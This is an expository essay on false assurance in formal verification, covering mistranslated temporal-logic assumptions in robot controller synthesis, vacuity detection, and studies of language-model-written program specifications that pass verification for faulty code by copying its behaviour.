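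GR(1) doesn't allow a guarantee of this form, but the general method does. A cooperative controller would then have to keep the lower left accessible but could block the upper right, for instance by standing in the upper middle cell forever, which makes the second condition false and so satisfies the guarantee. Spot would report that the two formulas are equivalent, although one of them brings the loophole back.

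### When the assumption is mistranslated

An error in an assumption has the opposite effect from the same error in a guarantee. If the translated assumption is too strong, A → G is too weak, because it doesn't require the controller to achieve G in some situations where the person expected it to. If the assumption is too weak, the whole formula is too strong. The search may then find no controller, which at least alerts the engineer. If it does find one, that controller achieves G in more environments than the person asked for, but the formula doesn't require it to protect anything that the translator left out of A.

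Requiring a robot to cooperate with its environment helps little when the assumption doesn't match the real environment. Suppose the translator writes "upper left" instead of "upper right" for the obstacle's second goal. A cooperative robot could wait in the lower right until the obstacle has visited the upper left, because the obstacle is always free to go there. But the real obstacle only travels between the lower left and the upper right, so the robot waits forever and never does its job, even though the intended assumption holds throughout.

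An omission can have a similar effect. Majumdar and colleagues consider an obstacle that must return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. If the formula doesn't mention recharging, the robot may wait in the lower middle cell for the obstacle to reach the upper right, while blocking the obstacle's path to the charger.

It would help more if the controller kept trying to achieve G after an assumption failed. Bloem and colleagues' 2014 paper describes an air traffic system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. Under A → G, the system may stop serving planes altogether if 100 arrive at once. If a translator had written 10 instead of 100, this could happen on an ordinary day.

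Some synthesis methods therefore give priority to controllers that achieve G even when A fails. Bloem and colleagues' 2015 method also does this where possible, so a wrong assumption doesn't prevent G if the controller can achieve G without it. In the maze, the controller can't, because an obstacle standing in the middle column can always keep the robot from its goal.

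## Verification that passes against the wrong property

The maze robot satisfied its formula by making the assumption false. A condition can also stay false without being forced to, and a sensible rule then passes without being tested. For example, "Every request must be acknowledged" holds in any system that never sends a request.

Hardware engineers had this problem long before language models wrote formulas. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote this figure and IBM's observation that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings.

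### Testing whether each part of a formula matters

Under IBM's definition, a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything else and the formula would still hold. This includes more than passes in which a condition never arises. Nobody can test every possible replacement, but if the part occurs only once in the formula, testing a single replacement is enough.

Whether to replace a part with "true" or "false" depends on its polarity. A part is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Making a positive part true more often can never make a true formula false, so the hardest replacement for it is "false". For a negative part, it is "true". If the formula still holds after the hardest replacement, it holds after every other replacement too.

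Take G(request → F ack), where ack stands for an acknowledgement. The implication is short for ¬request ∨ F ack, so request is negative and F ack is positive. This gives two tests:

- Replace F ack with "false". The result is equivalent to G ¬request, which holds if nobody ever sends a request.
- Replace request with "true". The result is equivalent to GF ack, which holds if acknowledgements keep coming whether or not anyone asks.

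All three systems in the table satisfy the original formula:

| System | G ¬request | GF ack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no requests and no acknowledgements | Holds | Fails | Vacuous: F ack doesn't matter |
| Sends requests, but the acknowledgement wire is stuck on | Fails | Holds | Vacuous: request doesn't matter |
| Acknowledges each request, and only then | Fails | Fails | Both parts matter |

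When a test fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect to see how the system satisfies the original formula. For the third system, the counterexample to G ¬request is a run that contains a request. Since the original formula holds, the run must also contain an acknowledgement.

Formulas that mention the same part twice are harder to test for vacuity. In G(p → X p), which requires p to stay true once it is true, p occurs once negatively and once positively. Replacing both occurrences with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that always holds, so a test based on these replacements would call every pass vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that under IBM's definition, adding an unrelated proposition to the model can change the verdict on such a formula. Later definitions avoid this, and under one of them, detecting vacuity for LTL is in the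 same complexity class as model checking.

### Vacuous passes that nobody minds

Shoham Ben-David, who co-wrote the 1997 IBM paper, was later more cautious. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest.

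The second system in the table suggests how this can happen. If the acknowledgement wire is stuck, the vacuous pass exposes a fault. But a device that regularly sends a "still here" signal would produce the same verdict, and its designers would see nothing wrong with the signal. The two findings may not conflict, since IBM's figure describes the first runs of new designs, when many things are still broken.

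Ben-David and colleagues therefore look only for a narrower kind of vacuity, which they call temporal antecedent failure. They take the case where the "if" part of a rule never comes true, as in the system without requests, and extend it to temporal logic. In their experience, this kind of failure always indicates a problem. Detecting it takes almost no extra computation, because the information is already in the automaton that the model checker builds for the formula.

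### Translation errors that the test exposes

Vacuity detection can catch some silent errors that tautology and contradiction checks miss, because it uses the system as well as the formula.

The most common mistake in Greenman and colleagues' study was leaving out "always", which turns the rule for the lecture-room blind into on → closed. This formula covers only the first moment, so if the projector starts off, it passes whatever the blind does later. The vacuity test replaces closed with "false", and the resulting formula, on → false, also holds, so the test reports a vacuous pass. The test would miss the same error in a model where the projector can start on with the blind closed, because on → false would fail there and the pass would not count as vacuous.

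The test would also flag the rule from *NL2RCtrl* that a robot can obey only by never entering the blue region. Even the maze robot's formula would fail, since it still holds when "false" replaces the robot's goals.

In hardware verification, language models can cause vacuous passes in another way. Engineers specify a circuit's behavior with assertions, which are short temporal formulas about its signals. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) warns that a model may write an assertion whose "if" part uses a signal that doesn't exist in the circuit. The condition may then never arise, and the verification tool proves the assertion within a few clock cycles. A count of proven assertions would include this one as a success. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) also treats vacuous passes as a continuing threat and presents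 a system that checks whether generated assertions are meaningful.

### Wrong formulas that pass for substantive reasons

A formula can be wrong even when every part of it affects whether it holds. The delivery robot's mistranslation, F freezer ∧ F lab, requires the robot to visit both places, so replacing either one with "false" makes the formula fail. Vacuity detection would therefore not flag the 7-step route that goes to the lab first.

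The reversed rule for the blind, G(closed → on), is a more troublesome case. Suppose the blind closes only when the projector is on and the lecturer presses a button, and opens again when the projector goes off. The reversed rule holds, because the blind is never closed with the projector off. Both parts matter:

- Replacing on with "false" gives G ¬closed, which fails because the blind sometimes closes.
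- Replacing closed with "true" gives G on, which fails because the projector is sometimes off.

But the lecturer can forget the button and run the projector with the blind open, which the intended rule forbids. The counterexamples from the two tests don't reveal the error either, because both look right to someone who has the intended rule in mind. One shows the blind closed while the projector is on, and the other can show the projector off and the blind open.

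Engineers can also test a formula by deliberately breaking the system and checking whether the formula then fails, a technique called mutation testing. If someone changes the program so that the blind never closes, the reversed rule still passes, which should make an engineer suspicious. But the intended rule can miss a fault too, because it still passes if the blind is permanently closed. Only someone who knows what the lecturer wanted can tell which of these results reveals a bad formula. The hardware system in *Closing the Loop* instead uses mutation to judge whether the verification set-up is strong enough to proceed.

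### Faulty programs that passed verification

Program verification provides the best measurements of how often this goes wrong. A program's specification states what its inputs must satisfy (the precondition) and what its result must satisfy (the postcondition), and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification can be good enough to verify one program but too permissive to rule out wrong ones.

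Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this with programs known to be wrong in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026). For 500 programming-contest problems, they collected 500 correct C programs and 903 faulty ones, all originally written by people. The faulty programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Three language models, with their reasoning modes switched off, received the English requirement and the code and wrote a specification for checking the code against the requirement. The researchers did not tell the models when the code was faulty. The verifier Frama-C then had 30 seconds to prove that the program met the specification.

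A faithful specification should make every faulty program fail. The last column of the table estimates how many of the programs that passed would be faulty if correct and faulty programs were equally common:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 33% |
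| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 39% |

False passes are rare in the middle columns, but genuine passes are fairly rare too, so with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than a third of passes would be wrong.

Most faulty programs failed verification, but often for reasons other than the bug. Only about a quarter of them received a specification that Wang and colleagues classified as faithful to the requirement. Others failed because the specification was invalid, described the wrong property or was too hard to prove. The same problems caused three quarters of the correct programs to fail, even with GPT-5.5, so a failure is weak evidence of a bug.

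The problem is clearer in simple programs, because the verifier can usually finish the proof. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 29 of the 48 correct programs without branches or loops passed verification (60%), as did 29 of the 72 faulty ones (40%). GPT-5.5's specifications did much better, passing 31 of the correct programs and 9 of the faulty ones. Almost no programs with nested loops passed, whether correct or faulty. The overall rate of false passes is therefore low in good part because the proofs are difficult. A stronger prover could raise that rate, since some specifications that now fail on complicated code may be wrong but satisfied by the code.

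### Too weak, or misled by the code

Wang and colleagues divide the false passes into two kinds. One of their contest problems asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each later figure adds all the neighbouring cells. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Suppose a faulty one returns 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 instead of 1 for the first figure. Two bad specifications would let it through:

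- "The result is at least 1" is weak. The faulty program satisfies it, and so does the correct one.
- "The result equals 2n(n + 1) + 1" is misled. It turns the program's mistake into the requirement.

The misled specification does more harm later. If someone corrects the program, verification starts to fail, and the correction looks like the bug.

Misled specifications accounted for more false passes than weak ones in all three models. They made up 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes, 48 of GPT-5.4-mini's 83 and 36 of DeepSeek-v4-pro's 69. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, wrote far fewer weak specifications, so most of its false passes came from specifications that followed the code.

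These figures make the exact split look more certain than it is. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running each program on up to 40 tests while a monitor stopped any run that broke the specification. They counted a false pass as weak if the monitor let through at least 60% of the wrong answers and stopped at most 10% of the right ones, and as misled otherwise.

This rule is odd, because a program that provably meets its specification should trigger the monitor mainly on inputs that the specification excludes. A specification that copied the faulty formula would accept every wrong answer and count as weak. The human labels are easier to interpret. People examined 25 false passes from each model and judged that the model had been misled in 19 of GPT-5.5's, 15 of DeepSeek-v4-pro's and 14 of GPT-5.4-mini's. These labels support the conclusion that models follow faulty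 code, even if 81.82% is too precise.

### Why the specification can't come from the code

A verifier checks a program against a specification, and the check is informative only if the two can disagree. If a model writes the specification by reading the code, the specification describes whatever the code does. As long as that description is accurate, the program passes whether or not it meets the original requirement.

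For the delivery robot, this would mean writing the formula from the planner's route. The robot goes to the lab and then the freezer, so the model writes F(lab ∧ F freezer), and the model checker confirms that the route satisfies it.

Pass rates favour this practice, however. On the correct programs, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of input and added up the results for the three models:

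| What the model received | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|
| Code only | 341 of 1,500 (22.7%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) |
| Requirement and function header | 139 of 1,500 (9.3%) |

In the diamond problem, when GPT-5.5 had only the correct code, it copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 into the specification, and Frama-C proved it at once. When GPT-5.5 also had the English requirement, it followed its wording and defined the count step by step, starting from 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells for each new figure. Proving that this definition matches the code takes induction, which Frama-C couldn't complete automatically. A team that chose its method by pass rate would therefore write specifications from the code alone, even though the specification based on the requirement was the one that could have exposed a wrong formula.

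Wang and colleagues used the code-only input just with correct programs, so they didn't measure how many faulty programs the resulting specifications would accept. Specifications written from code can still detect bugs introduced later if the original program is known to be correct, and earlier researchers used them this way.

Keeping the specification separate from the code helps only partly and is hard to enforce mechanically. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a system that generates verified programs and is supposed to use an external specification, along with a check that the generated code refers to that specification. The check can reject a program whose requirements are meaningful but written directly in the code, and it can accept one that refers to a named specification that is always true. The paper therefore reports three results separately: whether the verifier accepted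 the program, whether the program refers to its specification, and whether the specification means the right thing.

### Writing the specification in two stages

Wang and colleagues tried to keep the faulty code from influencing the model. In their system RULER, the model first works out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone. It is then given the code, writes the specification and revises it using Frama-C's messages. If a language model acting as a judge rates the specification as faithful, the revisions can end even though verification has failed. Earlier systems kept revising until verification passed, which is the wrong target when the program may be faulty.

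Across the three models, the share of faulty programs that received a faithful specification rose modestly, from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, the two stages without revision raised the number of such programs from 235 to 256, and revision then lowered it to 251. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated revision can pull a specification towards the faulty code. A failed proof may mean that either the program or the specification is wrong, and the verifier's message doesn't show which.

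HoarePrompt, an informal method, did better. It has a language model describe in English what is true at each point in the program and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones with this method. If there were equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, about 7% of its approvals would be wrong, compared with 13% of the passes based on GPT-5.5's formal specifications. A formal proof is more rigorous, but it shows only that the program meets the specification, which may misstate the requirement.

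Wang and colleagues' comparison makes the formal method look worse than guessing because it counts a faulty program as wrongly approved whenever the model did not write a faithful specification, even if verification failed. When scored only by the verifier's verdict, GPT-5.5's specifications have a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and faulty programs) of about 61%, compared with 91% for HoarePrompt.

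Newer models with reasoning enabled may well do better. But these are small programs with unusually detailed requirements. Industrial requirements omit more details, which would make models even more likely to take them from the code.

### How strong the evidence for false assurance is

Dantas and colleagues call a passing verdict based on a wrong formula "false assurance". They argue that the quality of the specification limits the whole process, however powerful the verification algorithm is, and they list the translation gap first among ten open problems. In the studies they reviewed, no translation method had an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

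The model of the system can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 turned written plans into formulas and finite-state models for a model checker. The method classified plans with an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but nobody verified that the generated models matched the plans.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as "very low" certainty and for the other two as "moderate". They use GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from "very low" to "high". A "very low" rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. Their literature search also missed relevant work, including ten already available papers that all three reviewers would have included.

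These ratings matter for estimating how often false assurance occurs. They matter much less for showing that it can occur, because that follows from what a model checker does, and the delivery robot's single run is enough to prove it.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

Sometimes the formula matches the text, but the text itself is wrong. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Nguyễn announced in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the forum for the proof language Lean. Lean had checked the proof, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had published two versions of the question. Aristotle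 had solved the easier one, which appeared in two 1997 problem collections and lacks a hypothesis found in the original 1996 paper. It had not solved the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it. If so, the error was already in the text, and comparing the Lean statement with either 1997 collection would have shown that they matched.
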